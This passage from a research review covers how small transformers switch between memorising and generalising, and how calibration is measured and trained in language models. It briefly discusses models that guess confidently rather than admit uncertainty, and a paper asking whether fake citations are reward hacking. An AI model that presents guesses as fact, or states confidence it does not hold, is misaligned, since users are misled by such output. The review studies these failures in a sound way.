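| 1,024 | 145,300 | Generalising |

With 16 to 128 tasks, the loss on new tasks fell towards that of the generalising predictor and then rose again as the network specialised. With 362 or more tasks, the network approached the generalising predictor and stayed close to it.

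Carroll and colleagues explain this as a changing trade-off between loss and complexity, which they measured with the local learning coefficient. For memorising networks, the coefficient rose with the number of tasks. It passed that of the generalising networks at about the number of tasks at which temporary generalising first appeared, as their explanation requires. Beyond 32 tasks, however, the coefficient stopped rising, although a predictor that fully memorised the tasks should keep getting more complex as tasks are added, so the networks may have memorised them only roughly.

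Measurements during training gave mixed support. For some of the smaller task sets in the intermediate range, the coefficient jumped at about the time the network began to specialise. For larger sets, the jump was weak or absent, possibly because other changes in the network hid it.

The posterior account also predicts that networks will always memorise eventually, but those trained on 362 or more tasks didn't. Carroll and colleagues reach no firm conclusion about why. The possible reasons they consider are too little capacity, too little training, networks becoming harder to change late in training, and a real difference between gradient descent and Bayesian updating. The coefficients of 362 tasks are only 2,896 numbers, which seems few for a network of this size to store, although it also has to compute with them. Wurgaft and colleagues found that some networks above the apparent threshold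 were still moving closer to memorising, relative to generalising, after 100,000 steps, which suggests that too little training is part of the reason.

### Generalising as unfinished memorising

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) offers a rival explanation, in which the generalising predictor is approximately a simplified version of the memorising one, and a learner passes through it on the way to the memorising one.

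In the two-slope example, let S be the sum of x × y over the n examples so far. The memorising predictor estimates the slope as tanh(S), a curve that levels off at −1 and 1. On the training tasks, the straight line that best approximates this curve is S/(n + 1). This is exactly the generalising predictor's estimate, because the two training slopes have the mean and variance that it assumes. A learner that fits this line first will generalise until it learns the curve's bends.

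Turnbull and Simon worked this out for kernel machines, which predict from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. In a regression problem with 16 training tasks, theory and experiment agreed for up to 50,000 training sequences. The theory predicts that the error on new tasks falls and then rises as the training set grows. Kernel machines cannot develop new internal features, so generalisation can appear and vanish without competition between internal mechanisms.

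They also tested transformers. They made the distribution of tasks closer to normal while keeping the number of tasks fixed, and this substantially delayed memorising. When a transformer memorises therefore depends on the distribution of tasks as well as their number. This result seriously challenges the idea of two separate solutions, at least in regression, but determining whether a transformer has separate mechanisms requires examining its internals.

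### What matching predictions can hide

Most of this evidence comes from comparing a network's predictions with those of the ideal predictors. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) point out in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* that different posteriors can give the same predictions. In one of their examples, two priors lead to the same average coefficients after one observation, so their point predictions agree. But for a particular new input, one forecast has a single peak and the other has two. This matters for calibration because a network that outputs only an average prediction, as in Carroll and colleagues' experiments, doesn't show how uncertain it is.

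Aswadi and colleagues instead have a network continue a sequence many times and estimate the task from each long continuation. The spread of these estimates shows which tasks the network treats as plausible. For instance, a network trained on biased coins and given 5 ones and 27 zeros produced a spread close to the exact posterior for the coin's bias. The method reproduced both the effect of the number of tasks and the temporary generalising in experiments on balls and urns, regression and sequences of states. Like the other comparisons, it relies only on the network's outputs.

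### Four predictors and their mechanisms

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, examined the networks' internal workings. Each task was a ten-state Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. They found that two-layer transformers moved between four predictors.

| | Counts of single states | Counts of neighbouring pairs |
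|---|---|---|
| Generalising | Predict states by how often they have occurred | Predict what has usually followed the current state |
| Memorising | Identify the training chain from state counts, then use its probabilities | Identify the training chain from pair counts, then use its probabilities |

Nearly all the networks began by counting single states. With fewer than about 94 chains, they then memorised. With more, they abruptly learned to generalise from pairs. Between about 94 and 7,000 chains, they later switched from generalising to memorising, and the estimated time before this switch grew very steeply as the number of chains approached 7,000.

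The pair-based predictors use different circuits. To generalise, the network builds an induction head: one layer records which state came before each position, and the next finds earlier occurrences of the current state and uses what followed them to predict the next state. To memorise, the network averages information about all the pairs into a "task vector" that identifies the chain. When Gibson and colleagues replaced this vector with one from another chain's sequence, the network's predictions followed the other chain. This intervention gives direct evidence about an internal strategy, which comparing outputs can't provide.

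They attribute the lower threshold to competing circuits forming at different speeds. With about 94 chains, some random starting points quickly led to an induction head, while others had not produced one after 50,000 steps. Slowing the learning of the induction head roughly doubled the threshold. Telling the network which chain it was seeing sped up memorisation and raised the threshold about tenfold.

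The posterior account does not easily explain the slowing experiment. The experiment changed the gradients but not the computations the network could perform, so every solution kept the same loss and complexity. A posterior over the network's parameters would have been unchanged, yet training took a different path. With fewer than about 7,000 chains, networks on either path should still end up memorising if trained for long enough. The race therefore seems to determine whether a network generalises during training, while loss matters more for the solution it ends with.

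Gibson and colleagues suggest that capacity sets the upper threshold. In a simplified model of the memorising circuit, removing one layer from the part that turns task vectors into predictions cut the threshold tenfold. The figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation, and another method gave about 5,000. If the explanation is right, a network above the threshold has a misspecified hypothesis class during training, because it cannot represent the memorising predictor. In this case the misspecification helps, because the network instead learns a predictor that also works on new chains.

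The task-vector circuit can generalise too. When Gibson and colleagues prevented induction heads from forming, sufficiently wide networks still showed all four kinds of behaviour. So two quite different procedures can produce nearly the same predictions.

### From small transformers to large models

In small experiments, researchers can calculate the best possible predictor, count the training tasks and repeat the training with one thing changed. These tests are out of reach for a large language model. Researchers have shown that a small transformer can learn a strategy that works on new tasks and then lose it while its training loss keeps improving, so the training loss alone does not reveal the change.

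The thresholds do not carry over to large models. They differ between these experiments, and Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks memorised more. Greater width might lead large models to memorise more tasks, but their training text is also far more varied, and nobody knows how to divide it into a definite number of tasks. Nor can anyone write down the ideal memorising and generalising predictors for ordinary text, so there is no way to measure where a large model falls between them.

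The mechanisms may transfer better. Researchers first identified induction heads in large language models, and other work has found task vectors in them, although Gibson and colleagues say nobody has traced the circuit that produces these vectors. Even if a large model has the same mechanisms, we still wouldn't know how often it relies on each, or whether it uses strategies that the small tasks don't allow.

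The new tasks in these experiments are also unusually favourable to the generalising predictor, because they come from the same broad distribution as the training tasks. In the two-slope example, the generalising predictor would also be overconfident if the new slope were 10. After four examples, it would predict an expected squared error of 1.2, but the actual figure would be 5.16. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar result from earlier work on transformers trained on an unlimited supply of tasks. Late in training, those networks got worse at rare tasks with very large coefficients, while their behaviour on typical tasks hardly changed.

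## Calibration measured in language models

Researchers can check a large language model's probabilities against the facts without needing an ideal predictor. The result depends on which probabilities they check and how developers trained the model. Models trained only on log loss are well calibrated about many of their own answers. Much of the overconfidence appears later, when developers train the models for other goals.

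### Three measures of confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computes a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" is the model's confidence in answer B. Base models, which are trained only to predict the next token, are usually well calibrated on such questions. OpenAI reported this for the base version of GPT-4 in 2023.

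Calibration is harder to measure on open-ended questions because one answer has many wordings. "Paris" and "It's Paris" begin with different tokens, so no single token's probability is the probability of answering Paris. Researchers therefore sample many answers to a question from the model, group those with the same meaning, and take the largest group's share as the semantic confidence. If 35 of 50 answers mean Paris, the semantic confidence is 70 per cent. A model is semantically calibrated if, among questions with a semantic confidence of 70 per cent, the most common answer is right 70 per cent of the time, and likewise at every other level of confidence.

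Another way to measure a model's confidence is to ask how sure it is. The number it gives is also generated text, and next-token training mostly teaches a model when people write "90%", which need not match how often the model is right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time, whether or not they are correct. The spread of their token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones substantially better than their stated confidence does.

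### Which models are semantically calibrated

Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple ran more than 650 tests of semantic calibration for *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. The models came from several families, including Qwen, Mistral and Llama, and ranged from 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. Two of the four datasets contained school and competition mathematics problems, and the other two contained factual questions. Each prompt included five worked examples, and the models answered every question 50 times.

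They tested base models and instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to act as assistants. Each type answered in three styles.

| Answer style | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| A word or phrase | Well calibrated | Often overconfident |
| A full sentence | Well calibrated | Often overconfident |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Underconfident on mathematics | Underconfident on school mathematics, overconfident on competition problems |

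Only base models that gave short or one-sentence answers were reliably calibrated. Size made little difference, and even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. A weak model can be calibrated if its answers vary a lot on the questions it tends to get wrong.

The underconfidence comes from how the measure works. If 30 of 50 chains of reasoning reach the right answer and the other 20 make different mistakes, the semantic confidence is 60 per cent. When this happens on many questions, the most common answer is almost always right, so the model appears underconfident.

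Three related versions of Mistral 7B help to isolate the effect of post-training, the training that follows the base model. The first is the base model itself. The second was also trained to imitate example answers, still using log loss, and its calibration stayed fairly close to the base model's. The third was further trained with direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones, and was significantly miscalibrated. The comparison covers only one family of models, but it suggests that changing the training objective affects calibration more than instruction tuning itself does.

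### Why a model has to foresee its own answer

Nakkiran and colleagues build on Błasiok and colleagues' theorem about relabelling and the latter's suggestion that training rarely misses an easy improvement. If a base model has a semantic confidence of 70 per cent on some questions but gets only 60 per cent of them right, it should learn to lower the probability of its most likely answer to those questions.

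A language model can only adjust the probabilities of tokens, which makes it difficult to adjust the probability of an answer's meaning. In an invented example, 70 per cent of a model's answers to a question about where a painter died mean Paris, and the rest mean Lyon. To bring Paris down to 60 per cent, the model would have to change the probabilities it gives to the first token.

| First token | Chance that the answer will be Paris | Probability before | Probability after |
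|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 100% | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| "Lyon" | 0% | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| "The" | 70% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Within sentences that begin with "The", the model must also lower the chance of Paris from 70 to 60 per cent when it names the city. To make these changes, it must be able to estimate, from the first token onward, how likely each continuation is to end in Paris. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, given those estimates, a small circuit on top of the model can make the changes. The model needs to estimate only which answer it is likely to give, not which answer is correct.

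Step-by-step reasoning breaks this mechanism because a model usually can't predict its final answer to a hard problem before working through it. To test the idea, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons for five Qwen base models to predict each model's distribution of answers from the question alone. On school mathematics, the models whose answers were easier to predict were also better calibrated.

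That is good support for the mechanism, though it comes from one model family and one dataset. The theory is also incomplete. The link between calibration and relabelling has a full proof, but the other two steps, that pretraining finds the easy improvements and that predictable answers make them easy, have proofs only of weaker claims.

If the account is right, a base model giving short answers resembles a hypothesis class that includes the corrected forecaster B. Selection by likelihood then favours calibration, at least on questions like those in the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect calibration on a dataset of common misconceptions, where people often write wrong answers.

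### Rewarding only correct answers

Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a question has two possible answers, with a 60 per cent chance that the first is right and a 40 per cent chance that the second is. If the model gives the first answer with probability s, its expected reward is

0.6s + 0.4(1 − s) = 0.4 + 0.2s.

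| Probability of giving the first answer | Expected reward | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.673 |
| 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.984 |
| 1 | 0.60 | Infinite |

Log loss is lowest when the model's probability matches the true 60 per cent. The reward keeps rising until the model always gives the first answer, so it is not a proper scoring rule for the model's probabilities. Always giving the likelier answer makes sense if only accuracy counts, but all 50 samples then agree, so the semantic confidence is 100 per cent on questions the model gets right 60 per cent of the time.

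Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, repair this by having the model state a confidence q along with its answer. The reward is

c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score. For an answer with probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)².

The best confidence to state is therefore p, which gives an expected reward of p². Since p² rises with p, the best answer is still the one most likely to be correct. In the example, the first answer has an expected reward of 0.36 at a stated confidence of 60 per cent, but only 0.20 at 100 per cent. The second answer has an expected reward of at most 0.16.

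Log loss would not work in place of the Brier score, even though it is also proper. The first answer, given with an honest confidence of 60 per cent, would earn 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero would earn 0, so the model would do better by giving that one. The Brier penalty can't cause this because it never exceeds 1.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They also tested the model on six other datasets. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

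| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other datasets | Calibration error on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with a second model estimating confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

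With the correctness reward, the calibration error equals the error rate in both settings (0.37 and 0.46), as it would for a model that assigned near-certainty to every answer. Adding the Brier term removed most of this calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy. In a separate experiment on mathematics, it cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. The calibration error on the other datasets was still large, at 0.21, which means that much of the improvement did not carry over to new kinds of question.

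The base model's stated confidence was very poorly calibrated, although Nakkiran and colleagues found base models well calibrated when confidence was measured by sampling. The prompts and datasets differ, but the contrast shows that calibration on one measure can be a poor guide to calibration on another. Damani and colleagues also measured confidence by the probability of the answer's tokens after the reasoning. This measure ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well, but its calibration error was 0.36. The reasoning usually contains an answer by that point, so the answer's tokens have probabilities near 1 even when the reasoning is weak.

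The Brier term also made the model more coherent. When it answered the same question several times, it gave high confidence to conflicting answers less often.

### Hallucination as a consequence of calibration

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model presents as fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that a calibrated base model will produce hallucinations even if its training text contains no errors. Suppose 20 per cent of the statements in that text are ones the model can't predict, such as strangers' birthdays, so it gives each a very low probability. If the model is calibrated, about 20 per cent of the statements it generates will also be ones it gives a very low probability. For each person, 364 of the 365 possible birthdays are wrong, so nearly all of those low-probability statements will be false.

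The general theorem gives a lower bound:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid statements / number of errors) − δ.

The misclassification rate measures how often the model's probabilities fail to separate true statements from false ones, in a test with equal numbers of each. In the example, the model rejects 20 per cent of the true statements, which is 10 per cent of the whole test, and doubling that gives 20 per cent. The last term, δ, is a weak measure of miscalibration that compares the total probability of the statements above the cut-off under the model with their total probability in the training text.

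A model could escape the bound by always replying "I don't know", but it would then predict text badly and δ would be large. Post-training could teach it to reply this way only when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that this rarely happens because most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can only help. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the work, compares two models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. Accuracy alone would rank o4-mini, which gave 24 per cent right answers and 75 per cent wrong ones, above gpt-5-thinking-mini, which gave 22 per cent right answers and 26 per cent wrong ones and declined to answer the rest.

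A revised version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, proposes stating the penalty for errors in the question. If a wrong answer loses L points and a right one earns 1, a model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L), which is 75 per cent for L = 3. In an experiment with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all four scored below zero with penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have scored higher by never answering. Having the models answer twice and abstain when the answers disagreed reduced errors but also lowered plain accuracy. The negative scores are some evidence against a purely incentive-based account, since clear instructions were not enough to make the models cautious. The habit of guessing could still come from training, as Kalai and colleagues suggest.

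The revised paper also says that models that don't hallucinate should be poorly calibrated. This claim uses a different measure of calibration from Damani and colleagues', so it doesn't conflict with their goal. A model that answers "I don't know" to questions about birthdays no longer matches the distribution of its training text, but the confidence it states can still be accurate.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects that the cause is the architecture, because a transformer has to produce a continuation and has no internal mechanism for withholding one. On this view, incentives affect only the style of what it writes. The objection is weak, because "I don't know" is also a continuation, and gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to give a specific answer about half the time. *Innovation* (2026) discusses the earlier framework on which the 2025 theorem builds, where a statement counts as a fact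 only if the source of the training text could produce it. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore hallucinate by writing something true that Wikipedia lacks. The theorem is less open to this criticism because it allows any division of statements into valid ones and errors.

The most useful reply may be *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026). It observes that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, the model's inability to recall a fact and training that rewards it for not admitting this, but don't separate them by experiment. It proposes comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to answer both kinds, but the honest reply is different.

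### Models in 2026

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models to state their confidence on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A person with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25 per cent would score 0.1875, and five models did worse than that. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367, although it was one of Google's newer models.

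These scores reflect knowledge as well as calibration. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7 per cent of the time. If it had stated 82.7 per cent confidence on every question, it would have been perfectly calibrated but scored 0.143, worse than its actual score. Claude Opus 4.6 shared the best score despite being underconfident in all four question categories. The ranking therefore shows which models gave the most useful probabilities, but not exactly which were best calibrated.

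Calibration was much worse on a harder task, forecasting whether a model can settle mathematical conjectures. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. The researchers removed problems that were unclear or already solved, which left 87. The model's average stated chance of success was 61.7 per cent, which implies about 54 solutions. It solved nine, or 10.3 per cent.

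| Stated chance of success | Problems | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 37.5% |
| 90% | 1 | 0% |

The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50 per cent every time. But the forecasts carried information, since about 71 per cent of the time a problem the model solved had a higher forecast than one it didn't solve. Relabelling could therefore turn them into useful probabilities, though nine successes are too few to do this precisely.

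The model picked its own problems. Picking high estimates tends to pick overestimates, but it would not make a forecaster calibrated at every level overconfident, because selecting cases by the forecast leaves calibration at each level unchanged. Because of the selection, the study provides no evidence about forecasts below 50 per cent. Khaitan and colleagues also note that some of the problems had similar solutions, so there were fewer than 87 independent tests.

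Other recent figures measure whether models abstain from questions they can't answer correctly. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 when answering factual questions without access to sources. It gives more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 came first for accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, but fifteenth on a measure of how often models abstain instead of answering wrongly. A model can evidently answer more questions correctly than other models without being better at abstaining when it would be wrong. But abstention is only a rough guide to calibration, because it also depends on how confident a model has to be before it answers.

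### What outputs leave unknown about internal strategies

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that one direction in models' internal activity carried well-calibrated information about whether an answer was correct, while stated confidence varied along another direction, almost at right angles to the first. Reading the accuracy signal and steering the stated confidence to match it substantially reduced the calibration error. The models' stated confidence was therefore poorly calibrated partly because it did not reflect information they already had.

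Good calibration is just as hard to interpret. Two models could each state 60 per cent confidence on a set of trivia questions and get 60 per cent of them right, but one might base its confidence on how strongly it recalls the answer and the other on how obscure the question looks. Their calibration scores would be identical as long as the obscure-looking questions were also the ones whose answers they failed to recall. Their confidence would differ on an obscure-looking question with a famous answer.

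Good calibration can also be limited to familiar questions, as it was for the memorising predictor. Damani and colleagues' model was much better calibrated on the kind of question it had trained on than on other kinds, so the procedure it had learned for judging its answers worked only partly on new material. Researchers can't identify that procedure from the scores alone. They would need to test the model on questions where the candidate procedures give different results, or intervene inside the network, as Gibson and colleagues did in small transformers.
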